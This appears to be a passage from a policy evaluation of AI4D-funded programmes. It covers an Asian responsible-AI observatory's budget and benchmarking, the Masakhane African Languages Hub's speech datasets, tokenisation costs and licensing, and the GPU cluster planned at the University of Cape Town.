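IDRC's bibliometric study uses published papers to estimate how many researchers in the region have such ties. Papers record where authors worked at the time, so the study could count people who have since left a listed institution. It could also miss people who receive equipment or data from one without mentioning it in their papers. The result is a reasonable first estimate, but IDRC will only learn the actual effect when it starts rejecting applicants.

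### The African observatory it follows

AI4D already funds an African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance runs. Its recent work gives some idea of what to expect in Asia. In the year to early 2026 it published a survey of public attitudes in South Africa, launched an interactive map of African AI projects, made a seven-part podcast and ran a free online course, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026*. The organisers planned the course for 200 people and had more than 1,000 registrations.

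The survey is the best model for the Asian partners to copy. Interviewers spoke to a nationally representative sample of 3,095 people and found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to. A government could use that finding if it plans to protect people by having companies tell them when AI made a decision about them, because many will not understand the notice. The usual sources for a country benchmark, such as laws, strategies and budgets, would not have revealed this lack of understanding.

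The course figure is weaker evidence because registering for an online course takes a minute. It shows that people want free training, but the number who finished would be more informative.

The African Observatory also had help that the Asian one lacks. AI4D gave it a grant to work with the Senegalese firm Niyel on coordinating the programme's three African policy hubs. The hubs talk to ministries, so the African Observatory can concentrate on research and communication. In Asia, the same four organisations have to do both jobs across two regions.

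A network of policymakers from five African countries, Indonesia and India already links the two continents. The Global Center on AI Governance provides its secretariat. The network met behind closed doors during the New Delhi summit to discuss infrastructure, regulation and safety. The Asian partners could use it to reach officials in two of their largest countries instead of setting up another forum.

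### What about CAD 1 million a year can cover

The observatory's grant averages just under CAD 1 million a year over three years. If the four organisations shared it equally, each would have about CAD 250,000 a year for salaries, travel, events and overheads. South and Southeast Asia have 19 countries by a common count, so covering all of them would leave about CAD 53,000 a year for each country.

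That is enough to collect basic evidence. The Global Index on Responsible AI was a CAD 3 million initiative, according to AI4D, and its first edition covered 138 countries, which is about CAD 22,000 per country. Its second edition drew on more than 150 researchers and 100,000 data points. The Global Center on AI Governance planned to release all of that evidence for reuse, so the observatory's partners needn't gather it again. Their review of existing indices suggests they intend to build on such work.

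Advice is harder to provide on a small budget. Someone has to follow a draft law through several versions, answer questions at short notice and keep in touch when the responsible official changes jobs. CAD 53,000 might pay for one experienced researcher for a year in some countries, with little left for anything else. The partners would probably achieve more by benchmarking the whole region lightly and advising four or five governments in depth.

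The partners have some freedom to choose which countries they work in. IDRC is extending AI4D to low- and lower-middle-income countries, so they can't put much effort into Singapore or Malaysia, except as examples for others. The risk is that they choose countries where they already have friends in government. Results are easiest to get there, but officials in those countries may need the help least.

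### Policy on paper and policy in practice

Researchers who benchmark AI governance will be tempted to count documents, because they can check in an afternoon whether a country has an AI strategy, while finding out whether anyone follows it may take months of interviews. If the score depends mainly on documents, a government can raise it by hiring a consultant to write a strategy, even if nobody follows it.

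The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental body, has a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030 that has some of the same problem. The roadmap sorts countries by readiness into "emerging", "promising" and "advanced" groups and gives each group a list of actions. The list for emerging countries begins with writing a national AI strategy and naming an agency to carry it out. Later actions include enforcing data protection and monitoring risks, which are closer to practice but much harder to score.

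The roadmap also explains why earlier efforts in the region have faltered. Agencies have unclear mandates, and their plans overlap or contradict one another. Responsible AI often comes second to projects that attract venture capital. More written policy would fix little of this, and more guidelines from the observatory could make the overlap worse.

A good benchmark would therefore include evidence that governments can't produce just by writing policy documents. The partners could ask how many complaints about automated decisions a regulator received and resolved, or whether a ministry has ever refused to buy an AI system on safety grounds. They could also test a small sample of public services themselves. These measures are more expensive and less complete, and some governments won't cooperate. Still, reliable answers for eight countries would be more useful than scores for all 19 based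 on published strategies.

The repository will also contain too few failed projects, because developers have no reason to submit the ones they abandoned. Officials who see only successes will underestimate how often AI tools fail after the pilot. The partners could correct for this by returning to each project after a year and recording whether anyone still uses the tool.

ASEAN also plans a regional repository of use cases, which the roadmap lists among the actions for emerging countries. Those governments probably have the least capacity to maintain one, so the observatory could maintain it for them if it and ASEAN agree on a format early. The observatory could also include South Asia, which ASEAN's plan leaves out. ASEAN may also need new help to carry out the roadmap, because USAID, which paid for it, has since been restructured.

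### Whether governments will take the advice

AI4D's record in Africa is encouraging up to a point. In the programme's first year, grantees helped draft national AI strategies in six countries. The FCDO also counted 11 new policies or regulations "informed" by AI4D evidence, exactly meeting the milestone. But "informed" can mean that a grantee wrote a chapter or that an official read a briefing, and the count doesn't show how the policies would have differed without AI4D.

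In the better-documented cases, someone took part directly in making policy. In Ghana, the researcher who leads AI4D's lab in Kumasi contributed directly to the national strategy. LIRNEasia could plausibly play that role in Sri Lanka, and it has a senior policy fellow who writes about AI in Pakistan. Such direct involvement will be harder in countries where none of the four partners knows the ministry well.

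Governments in Asia also have strong reasons to put growth first. IDRC cites a UN Development Programme estimate that AI could raise the region's annual GDP growth by about two percentage points. A finance minister who believes that figure will not welcome advice that seems likely to slow adoption. The partners may be more persuasive if they show that safeguards help adoption. For instance, patients stop using a health chatbot that has given them bad advice.

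Scoring governments can also conflict with advising them. A ministry that receives a poor rating may stop talking to the partners, and knowing this could lead them to soften the rating. Publishing the scoring rules before collecting any data would help, as would having someone outside the four organisations check the results.

### What success would look like by early 2029

The observatory's three years end in early 2029, and the current phase of AI4D ends that March, so there is almost no room for delay. By then the partners should have published the underlying data and at least two rounds of benchmarks using the same method, so that readers can see where countries stand and whether they have changed.

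A few well-documented policy changes would be more convincing than a long list of policies the observatory informed. The best evidence would be a regulation, budget line or purchasing rule in two or three countries that officials themselves trace to the observatory's work, with an earlier draft to show what changed. The evidence would be stronger if the measure had been in force long enough for someone to have used it. Numbers of workshops, downloads and newsletters would show only that the partners had been busy.

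The repository should by then include projects that failed, and people outside AI4D should be using it. A database of AI projects goes out of date within a year or two, and the grant pays for updates only until the funding ends, so by 2028 the partners should also have found a university, a regional body or another funder willing to maintain the repository.

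## The Masakhane African Languages Hub: making AI work in 40 languages

The Masakhane African Languages Hub funds the recordings, text and tests that developers need to build AI in African languages. For example, a health service in Uganda could use a hub-funded dataset to adapt an existing speech recogniser to Luganda, so that patients who can't read could ask questions by voice.

### Why AI does worse in these languages

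Language models learn mostly from web text, and most African languages have little of it. Wikipedia and FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages for training models, contain far less text in African languages than in others, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). The report also compiles earlier results on reading comprehension, translation and two other tasks, in which African languages had the lowest average scores on every model. Speech data is scarce too. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio, while FLEURS, a standard multilingual speech collection, has about 12 hours per language.

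Written text also has to be split into pieces, called tokens, by a program called a tokeniser. The tokeniser usually keeps a common English word as one token, but splits a word that was rare in the text it was built from into several. The extra tokens raise the price of using a model, because AI companies charge by the token. They also leave less room for a long conversation, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 20 African languages with English using translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokeniser, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many.

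Somide treats the ratio of tokens per word as the ratio of costs, which probably overstates the penalty for languages that build long words, such as Amharic and Zulu. An English sentence of ten words has about 12 tokens, at roughly 1.2 tokens a word. A ten-word Amharic translation, at about 8.9 tokens a word, would have 89 tokens and cost 7.4 times as much to process. But Amharic often fits into one word what English spreads over two or three. If the translation had only seven words, it would have 62 tokens and cost about five times as much as the English, which would still be a serious problem for a free advice line.

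More tokens per word also go with more wrong answers. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, and the models scored 30 percentage points lower on average than in English. For the ten models whose tokens could be counted, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 of those results remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The tokeniser may not be the main cause, because languages with poor tokenisation usually have little training text too.

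Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the measured gap is out of date. The strongest of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 91% in English and 76% in the African languages, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 86% and 51%. If better models generally have smaller gaps, the gap is probably smaller for today's models, at least in languages with a fair amount of text online.

### How well speech recognition works

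Many of the hub's intended users can't read well or prefer to speak, so speech recognition matters at least as much as text. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "do not take two tablets" and the transcript reads "do take two tablets", one of the five words is missing, so the error rate is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% when a model adds many words that weren't spoken.

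Whisper's error rate exceeds 100% in several African languages. In Bambara, which is widely spoken in Mali, its large-v3 version had an error rate of 121%, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026). An earlier version had a rate of 107%, and a copy of that version adapted to Bambara had a rate of 59%. The adapted copy would still be hard to use, but the improvement shows how much some recordings in the right language can help.

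Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, ran the most useful test for judging the hub's approach. They measured how well existing models transcribed unscripted speech in 19 African languages, then trained models on recordings in each language (fine-tuning) and measured again. The table compares Meta's largest Omnilingual model without fine-tuning to a smaller one with it.

| Language | Large model, no extra training | Smaller model, fine-tuned |
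|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Shona | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 37.0% |
| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 52.3% | 31.5% |

In Luganda, the number of errors in a 100-word message fell from about 32 to 11. Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, remained close to unusable even with about 80 hours of training recordings. For each of seven languages, the researchers also trained a model on only the other 18, and each time it did worse on the language left out than before the extra training. This result supports paying for data language by language, as the hub does.

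The Luganda error rate also depends heavily on the test. The 11.2% is for people describing pictures, in recordings from the same project as the training data. When the researchers tested the same model on Luganda speakers reading sentences aloud, its error rate was 51.3%, worse than before the fine-tuning.

More training data doesn't always make speech recognition much more accurate. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's error rate in Kinyarwanda fell from 100% to 32% as researchers added training hours, but accuracy in some other languages barely improved after 100 hours. On *AfriVox-v2* (2026), a test of African speech in everyday conditions, a model called Sahara-v2 had the best average error rate, 23.8%. The test also scores sentences with names and numbers separately, which is sensible because getting a dose or village name wrong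 matters more than missing a word like "the".

### From volunteers to a grant-maker

Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, two South African researchers, started Masakhane as a volunteer project after the 2018 Deep Learning Indaba, an annual meeting for African machine learning. The name means "we build together" in isiZulu, according to Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map*, which counted over 60 participants in 15 countries. By April 2021, Masakhane had more than 400 volunteers from over 20 African countries (Fourie-Basson, 2021, *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*). The community still makes shared tools, including an open platform for labelling text.

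The hub is a newer body inside the Masakhane Research Foundation, with paid staff. The FCDO and the Gates Foundation probably agreed to fund it in 2024, since Masakhane was already advertising for a Grants & Operations Manager in March 2025. Chair, the hub's director, previously worked on African language and technology projects at the Mozilla Foundation. Lammy's description of the hub as "genuinely African-led" has some basis, since Africans founded the community and run the hub, though the money comes mostly from Britain, Canada and the United States.

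The hub shortlisted 93 applicants from 22 countries in its first call for proposals, in 2025, and made four awards. The four winners were still at the contract stage in January 2026, according to Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026).

The second call came out in mid-January 2026, about a month before the New Delhi summit. It listed the FCDO as a funder, along with IDRC, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, so Britain's support for the hub was public before Lammy announced it. First proposals were due on 25 January, eleven days after the hub's webinar for applicants. Such a short deadline favours organisations that already have a project written up, and those are rarely the ones working on the most neglected languages.

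### Which 40 languages, and which 50?

The January call offered money for three kinds of work, as Onyeagoro (2026) set out in *Masakhane Hub Launches RFP to Build AI Datasets for 50 African Languages*:

- large collections of recorded speech in 18 languages, for training speech recognisers;
- collections of images, text and speech in 40 languages, for translation and education tools;
- studies of how AI models perform in real African settings, which the call describes as benchmarking "in the wild".

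The call's headline figure is 50 languages, but the lists of 18 and 40 add up to 58. If the total is exactly 50, at least eight languages must be on both lists. An overlap of eight would leave ten languages with only the large speech collections and 32 with only the mixed ones. The 50 may be a round number, though, since Masakhane elsewhere describes the hub's goal as "50+".

The UK's figure of 40 African languages probably comes from the second item. If so, the UK's promise to make AI accessible in 40 languages depends on a plan to produce datasets in 40 languages, many of which would have no large speech collection. A dataset of captioned pictures could help someone build a reading app, but it wouldn't be enough to build a telephone service that farmers can talk to. Without a published list of the 40 languages, nobody outside the hub can check progress on any of them.

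### How to make a speech dataset

The best-documented example of the process is WAXAL, a speech collection that Google and its African partners built without the hub. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps they took, which would be much the same for a hub grantee with money for speech data.

1. **Find speakers.** WAXAL's partners recruited 5,021 people for the speech recognition recordings and aimed for a balance of ages and sexes. This can be harder than it sounds. A Bambara project recorded 512 people in and around southern Mali but couldn't balance men and women, because of cultural and security constraints, according to *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025).
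2. **Explain the project and get consent.** Speakers need to know that strangers, including companies, may use their voices. WAXAL's participants agreed to release under a permissive licence.
3. **Record.** Participants described pictures in their own words for at least 15 seconds, in their homes, offices or outdoors. Reading from a script is cheaper to organise, but people don't talk the way they read.
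4. **Transcribe.** The partners paid local language experts to write down what people said. They did this for only 10% to 17% of the audio, which suggests that transcription is the bottleneck.
5. **Check.** Reviewers rejected 5.1% of the recordings for noise and other faults and removed personal details. A second expert checked over 30% of the transcripts, and the two experts' versions differed by 4.8% of characters on average.
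6. **Set some speakers aside for testing.** A model that has trained on someone's voice will do unusually well on that person, so the test should use only new voices.
7. **Choose a licence and publish.** WAXAL has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use the data, even commercially, if they credit the source.

Somebody has to keep fixing faults in a dataset after it is published and the grant ends. When Olufemi and colleagues began using WAXAL, they found transcripts that were cut short or didn't match the audio, and had to remove thousands of clips.

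The timetable is also a concern. WAXAL's partners collected their recordings from January 2021 to March 2024. A project that won a grant in mid-2026 and took as long would finish in late 2029, after the current phase of AI4D ends. The hub's grantees can save time by covering fewer languages each and reusing existing tools, but they have little room for delay.

### LINGUA Africa and who paid for it

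The hub's third round, LINGUA Africa, attracted more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The organisers chose 26, about 3%, and announced them at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos. Winners could receive up to USD 250,000. Some receive cash and computing credits and others only credits, according to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement Successful Applicants*.

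The winning projects cover more than 50 "languages, dialects, and sign languages", according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. This figure is separate from the 50 in the January call and includes four dialects of Hausa. Kiswahili, which is widely spoken, appears in five projects. The list also includes Tanzanian Sign Language, Tjwao and Doma. Only small communities speak Tjwao and Doma, so a company would have little commercial reason to support them. Five of the 26 lead organisations are outside Africa: three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates.

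Ten of the projects mention health or medicine in their titles, including a maternal health speech dataset from Makerere University in Uganda and a telemedicine app in Krio, the common language of Sierra Leone. These could be among the most valuable projects but also the most dangerous, since Olufemi and colleagues warn that even their fine-tuned models make too many errors to be used in healthcare without further checks. The medical projects should have to report errors on drug names, doses and the word "not", as well as an overall error rate.

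It isn't clear that British money paid for any of the 26 projects. At the summit, Chair presented LINGUA Africa as a joint effort that included the AI4D funders, and AI4D's *LINGUA Africa* page advertised the call. But when the awards were announced, both the hub and Microsoft named the partners as the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google.org, and didn't mention the FCDO or IDRC. Most likely, AI4D helps pay for the hub's staff and its own calls, while the other three paid for these awards. The FCDO could fairly claim to have helped build the organisation that ran the competition, but it shouldn't count the 26 projects as results of the £58 million unless it can show that it paid for them.

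### Seven hundred million speakers

Estimates of how many people this work will help vary widely. Microsoft counts more than 500 million speakers of the LINGUA Africa languages, the UK gives a figure of 700 million, and the hub hopes to "empower" one billion people by 2029. Diack and colleagues put Africa's population at 1.3 billion, so the UK's figure would be over half the continent and the hub's about three-quarters.

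All these totals depend on the counting method. WAXAL covers 27 languages, including Kiswahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic, which its makers describe as representing "over 100 million speakers". The UK's figure for 40 languages is seven times as large. The WAXAL figure is surely too low, but the size of the gap also depends on whether the count includes second- and third-language speakers. Many Africans speak several languages, so adding up the speakers of each can count the same person two or three times.

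Even a perfect count of a language's speakers would be a poor guide to how many people will use a service in it. For example, a farming advice service might be offered in a language with ten million speakers. If a quarter of them farm and make their own decisions about crops, half of those have a phone and can afford the call, one in ten of those hears about the service and tries it, and half of those use it again, the service would have 62,500 regular users, fewer than 1% of the speakers. These proportions are invented, and a popular service could do much better, but some people are lost at each step, and a dataset affects only some of the steps.

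Google, Meta and OpenAI are also improving their models in the largest African languages, so some speakers would have had a usable service without the hub. The hub could do more good by concentrating on languages that companies are likely to ignore, even if it helped fewer people.

### African Next Voices and WAXAL

Two other projects have been collecting African speech on a scale similar to what the hub plans. African Next Voices is a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. Google Research developed WAXAL with universities in Uganda and Ghana and three other African organisations.

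| | African Next Voices | WAXAL |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Up to 20 of the most widely spoken | 27, of which 19 have data for speech recognition |
| Size | A goal of tens of thousands of hours | About 2,340 transcribed hours, 11,760 untranscribed and 247 of studio speech |
| Leadership | Three African institutions | Google, with collection led by five African partners |
| Backers | Gates Foundation, with support from Meta | Google, with a Gates Foundation co-author |

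The African Next Voices figures come from *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's paper on its speech model, and describe what the consortium planned to collect. Finished parts are now being released, including a Bambara collection of about 423 hours. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) presents the South African collection. The WAXAL figures are for data already available to download.

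African Next Voices seems the closer model for the hub because African institutions lead it. WAXAL is more consistent, with the same kind of recordings for all 19 of its speech recognition languages, so researchers can compare them directly. African Next Voices made different choices in different places. In Mali, for instance, the team limited the range of accents to make training simpler, so a recogniser trained on that data may work less well for speakers from the north.

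The hub plans to fund 18 languages and could easily choose ones already covered by the other two projects, which include up to 20 and 19 languages. Some repetition would help, since even Luganda needs more than one kind of recording. But a third large Hausa collection would probably be less useful than a first one in another language. The Gates Foundation is involved in all three projects, so it's well placed to stop them duplicating one another.

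### Who owns the recordings, and who profits

Applicants to the January call had to share everything they produced as "digital public goods", under open licences such as CC-BY, according to fundsforNGOs. Tech Economy reported that LINGUA Africa has a similar rule. Critics usually object that such rules give valuable data away. A village may spend months recording its language, and a foreign company can then train a commercial product on the recordings and owe the village only an acknowledgement.

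The companies best able to use the data also help pay for it. Google.org funds the hub, and Meta gave money and other resources to African Next Voices, which it lists as a source of partner-created data for its Omnilingual model. Meta released the model openly, so African developers benefit too. But even with open licences, a company with thousands of GPUs can do more with a free dataset than a start-up in Kampala can.

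Supporters of open data reasonably reply that restrictions tend to hurt small users most. WAXAL had been public for only a few months when a mostly African team with limited resources used it to produce more than 100 speech models. If the team had needed to negotiate with five data owners, it might never have started. Licences that ban commercial use can also restrict the wrong companies. The WaxalNet models built on MMS, an earlier Meta system, inherit such a ban, so a Ugandan company can't sell a service based on them, while Meta isn't bound by the ban because it owns MMS.

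Others want a licence that treats rich and poor users differently. African lawyers, including Chijioke Okorie, a co-author of Swivuriso, drafted the Nwulite Obodo licence, which lets people in developing countries use data freely and asks users elsewhere to share the benefits. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further and kept control of its recordings, allowing only uses that benefit Māori. Both approaches are fairer in principle than a flat open licence, but they are hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular recording, and few community groups can afford to sue one that did.

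WAXAL's partners kept full ownership of their data, but once they released it under CC-BY, anyone could use the recordings for any lawful purpose, and the partners can't withdraw that permission. Their ownership now mainly gives them control over data they haven't released.

Open licences are probably the right default for the hub, because taxpayers and charities are paying and the aim is for as many people as possible to build things. But to do more for the speakers, the hub could require grantees to pay them as well as the transcribers, tell them plainly that companies may profit from their voices, and let communities choose a tiered licence. Some material, such as sacred stories or medical conversations, shouldn't be public at all.

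### What would show that the hub is working

The hub should start by publishing its list of languages, with the best error rate available in each before its grants began. For speech, it could then repeat the test every year with new speakers and at least two kinds of recording, such as phone calls and people reading aloud. The Luganda results show that one kind isn't enough. The tests should include the latest commercial models, because a fall in error rates might come from Google or OpenAI rather than the hub.

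A fixed standard for "works" would help too. One reasonable rule would be that native speakers correctly understand at least 90 of 100 ordinary requests when they hear only the machine's version. A medical service would need a much stricter rule. WAXAL describes a similar test, in which an AI model judged whether transcripts kept their meaning. The model's scores mostly agreed with those of native speakers in the two languages checked, so this might be a cheap way to cover the rest.

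The most convincing evidence would be that, by 2028, several organisations with no grant from the hub are running services built on its data, and that people still use those services a year after launch. The services would also have to run on equipment their operators can afford. On a single processor thread, the most accurate models in the WaxalNet study took four to five times as long as the recording to transcribe speech, while a slightly less accurate type ran about four times faster than real time. A clinic with an old laptop could therefore use only the less accurate type.

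## The African Compute Initiative: a shared GPU cluster in Cape Town

Training a speech recogniser for Luganda or Bambara takes computing power as well as recordings. The University of Cape Town plans to supply some of that power through the African Compute Initiative, a cluster of GPUs that researchers across Africa will be able to use over the internet.

GPUs suit AI because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once. One GPU is enough for a small model, but engineers split the work for a larger one among several GPUs, which must exchange results many times a second. A cluster is a group of servers with a network fast enough for this exchange, shared storage for the data, and a scheduler, the program that decides whose job runs next. A current server such as Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT*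 holds eight network cards and eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, which have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total.

### How few GPUs African researchers have

The most quoted figure on the shortage is that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, the AI competition platform that Lee founded. About 1% had GPUs at work, and another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, mostly on a budget of about USD 1,000 a month. Everyone else used an ordinary laptop or Google's free Colab service. The analysis is more than two years old, and some Zindi users are probably students who can manage with Colab. The figure is a fair guide to how few people have powerful hardware, but it doesn't show how many projects fail for lack of it.

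Public supercomputers don't fill the gap. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones with GPUs as of September 2025.

| Country | GPUs | Year of chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 48 V100 | 2017 |
| South Africa | 36 V100 | 2017 |
| Morocco | 20 A100 and 12 H100 | 2020 and 2022 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 24 K80 | 2012 |
| Tunisia | 8 A100 | 2020 |

That makes 148 GPUs, only 40 of which use a design from 2020 or later. The South African machine belongs to the national computing centre, which ITWeb reported was running at 100% capacity. Strive Masiyiwa, founder of the technology company Cassava, said in November 2025 that he had been told the whole continent had only 80 Nvidia GPUs (Mzekandaba, 2025). That figure can only be right if it excludes the older chips.

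Renting is awkward too. Cloud companies usually ask for an international bank card, but Manouan and colleagues point out that only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Few of those companies accept mobile money. They also charge in US dollars, so a fall in the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi raises the price in local currency.

Hardware is only part of the shortage. *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi et al., 2026) reports a survey of research institutions in 28 countries, whose average readiness score was 40.1%. GPUs, software and internet connections were among the weakest areas, and the connection problem often seemed to lie inside the campus rather than in the national network. The score is approximate because the institutions rated themselves and only 67 of the 118 responses were usable.

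Modern GPUs are now arriving in Africa. Cassava runs a supercomputer in Cape Town that ranks 36th in the world, according to DailyNews' *Cassava supercomputer ranked 36th on TOP500 list* (2026). In August, three other companies announced a South African AI cloud with more than 400 B300 GPUs (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* noted that the companies gave no date for starting service. For universities, the shortage is therefore increasingly one of money and technical help.

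### The design

The university will put GPU servers, several petabytes of storage (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and a fast network in its refurbished data centre. The system will run on OpenStack and Ceph, which are both free software. OpenStack divides a pool of servers into virtual machines, so each team has its own workspace. Ceph spreads copies of files across many disks, so nobody loses data when one disk fails.

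The same software already runs ilifu, a research cloud at the university that has served astronomers and biologists since 2015 and has more than 600 active users. A group of South African universities and the government's science department fund ilifu, according to the University of Cape Town (2025). Reusing a familiar system should save months of work and prevent many mistakes. Some risk remains because training one AI model across several servers strains the network more than running many smaller, separate jobs.

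Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare a job, submit it while they have a connection and collect the results later. This helps with interruptions, but large datasets could still be slow to upload. The Bambara speech collection mentioned earlier has about 423 hours of audio, or roughly 49 gigabytes in a common uncompressed format. Uploading it over a steady connection of five megabits a second would take 22 hours, so posting a hard drive might be easier.

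Users will log in with their home university accounts, so the Cape Town staff won't have to check every applicant's identity. A small college without a suitable login system would need another way to get access. Korir and colleagues suggest that national research and education networks, which connect universities to the internet, could provide one. About 38 of these networks operate in Africa.

According to IDRC, the project provides cloud and on-site computing, mainly to people at universities, and also studies what African researchers need so that governments and donors can invest sensibly. ITWeb's *UCT to host continent's largest university AI cluster* (2026) lists climate models, epidemic forecasts, African-language AI and astronomy among the expected uses. AI4D's university labs will have access, and the programme's African safety hub is also at the University of Cape Town.

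### Targets and progress

In March 2026 the University of Cape Town aimed to have the cluster running within 12 months. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and 300 by the end of year three, at five or more institutions.

These targets are modest, since ilifu already has twice as many users. The university could also easily meet them without helping many people elsewhere in Africa, for example with 280 local users and five at each of four other South African universities. It hasn't said what makes a user "active", so someone who logs in once a month to run a class exercise might count the same as someone who trains a malaria model for weeks. The number of GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) used by people outside Cape Town, and outside South Africa, would be a much better test.

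The project's first workshop took place on 7 and 8 May 2026. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, describes it as a working session to test assumptions, with the technical design, access rules and scale of demand still unsettled. The account, published in late June, mentions no hardware order. Less than four months now remain before the deadline of late March 2027. The team has run ilifu for a decade and can install servers quickly once they arrive, but buying them may take longer. Institutions surveyed by Korir and colleagues reported import restrictions and administrative delays, and Korir and colleagues warn that a slow purchase can run past the expiry of both the supplier's quotation and the grant.

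The 35 experts at the workshop also concluded that national data laws make a single hub in Cape Town "structurally insufficient", according to Mozilla, whose foundation helped organise the event. A hospital in another country, for example, may not be allowed to send patient scans to South Africa. One answer is to send the model to the hospital and train it there. Another is to place smaller clusters in several countries, but that would spread a limited budget over more buildings, technicians and power supplies. One hub should work well enough for public data, such as openly licensed speech recordings.

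### The G7 promise and the missing American partner

IDRC promised CAD 1.5 million for computing as part of a set of AI measures that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, announced at the close of the 2025 G7 summit. IDRC listed the funding under the heading "AI for Everyone". It can support GPUs, data centres and cloud services, as well as research into methods that need less computing. If all of it went to Cape Town, it would cover about 18% of the project's CAD 8.37 million. The G7 leaders also said they intended to expand the group of AI funders to which IDRC belongs.

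The United States was an early partner. AI4D lists USAID as a source of additional money for the current phase, and IDRC's page on the compute project still describes the work as partly a collaboration with the agency. But the US government dismantled USAID in 2025. In May 2026, Mozilla listed the project's funders as Canada, the FCDO, the Gates Foundation and "other partners".

None of these organisations says how much USAID promised or how much it paid. The Canadian money came a few months after the American cuts, so it may have replaced some of the lost funding. The project has continued despite losing a major partner, which suggests the remaining funders want it to go ahead.

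### What the budget could buy

The university hasn't published how many GPUs it will buy. A rough estimate can start by assuming that half of the CAD 8.37 million (about USD 6 million) goes on GPU servers and the rest on storage, networking, staff, cloud time and research.

Published prices vary widely. Morgan Stanley estimates that the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack cost about USD 2.5 million, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. That is roughly USD 35,000 each, excluding the rest of the server. In China, a complete B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and nearly 7 million yuan (USD 1 million) by April 2026, according to Invezz's *Nvidia B300 server prices in China surge amid supply crunch* (2026).

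| Price used | Cost of eight GPUs | GPUs for USD 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only (Wccftech) | USD 280,000 | 80 |
| Complete server, China, late 2025 (Invezz) | USD 570,000 | 40 |
| Complete server, China, April 2026 (Invezz) | USD 1 million | 24 |

The first row is an upper limit that no buyer could reach. The last reflects a shortage in China caused partly by export controls and a crackdown on smuggling, so a South African university should pay less. Forty GPUs is a reasonable guess. (On the larger budget of USD 10 million that IDRC has given elsewhere, the same calculation gives 64 GPUs.) Nvidia's servers will cost over 15% more in many cases from early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). If the purchase waits until then, USD 3 million would buy four servers at the higher price instead of five.

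Forty GPUs would probably be enough to support the university's claim to have Africa's largest GPU cluster dedicated to AI research in higher education, since Morocco's university supercomputer had 32 recent GPUs in 2025. The cluster is still tiny by international standards. The LUMI supercomputer in Finland has nearly 12,000 GPUs.

What could 40 GPUs train? A language model needs about six calculations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token of text. To adapt an existing model with 8 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of new text, takes

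6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

A current GPU performs perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice, so one GPU would finish in about 13 hours, and a server with eight GPUs would finish in under two hours. Fine-tuning a speech recogniser is similarly manageable. Dozens of teams could do this kind of work every month.

Training the same model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take the whole cluster about 17 days if the GPUs were busy 80% of the time. This is possible, but nobody else could use the cluster during the run. The training would also need far more text than any African language has online, so a lack of data would limit most language projects before a lack of GPUs did.

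The cluster is too small to train frontier models, although Jonathan Shock, who leads the project, has said it will let Africans "work at the frontier of AI". Meta used 16,000 H100 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B, and Manouan and colleagues assume the run lasted three months, which comes to about 35 million GPU-hours. Even if each new GPU did the work of two and a half H100s, the cluster would have to run non-stop for about 40 years to match that. But one server has enough memory to run an open model with a trillion parameters, so researchers could test very large models in African languages or check them for dangerous answers without sending anything abroad.

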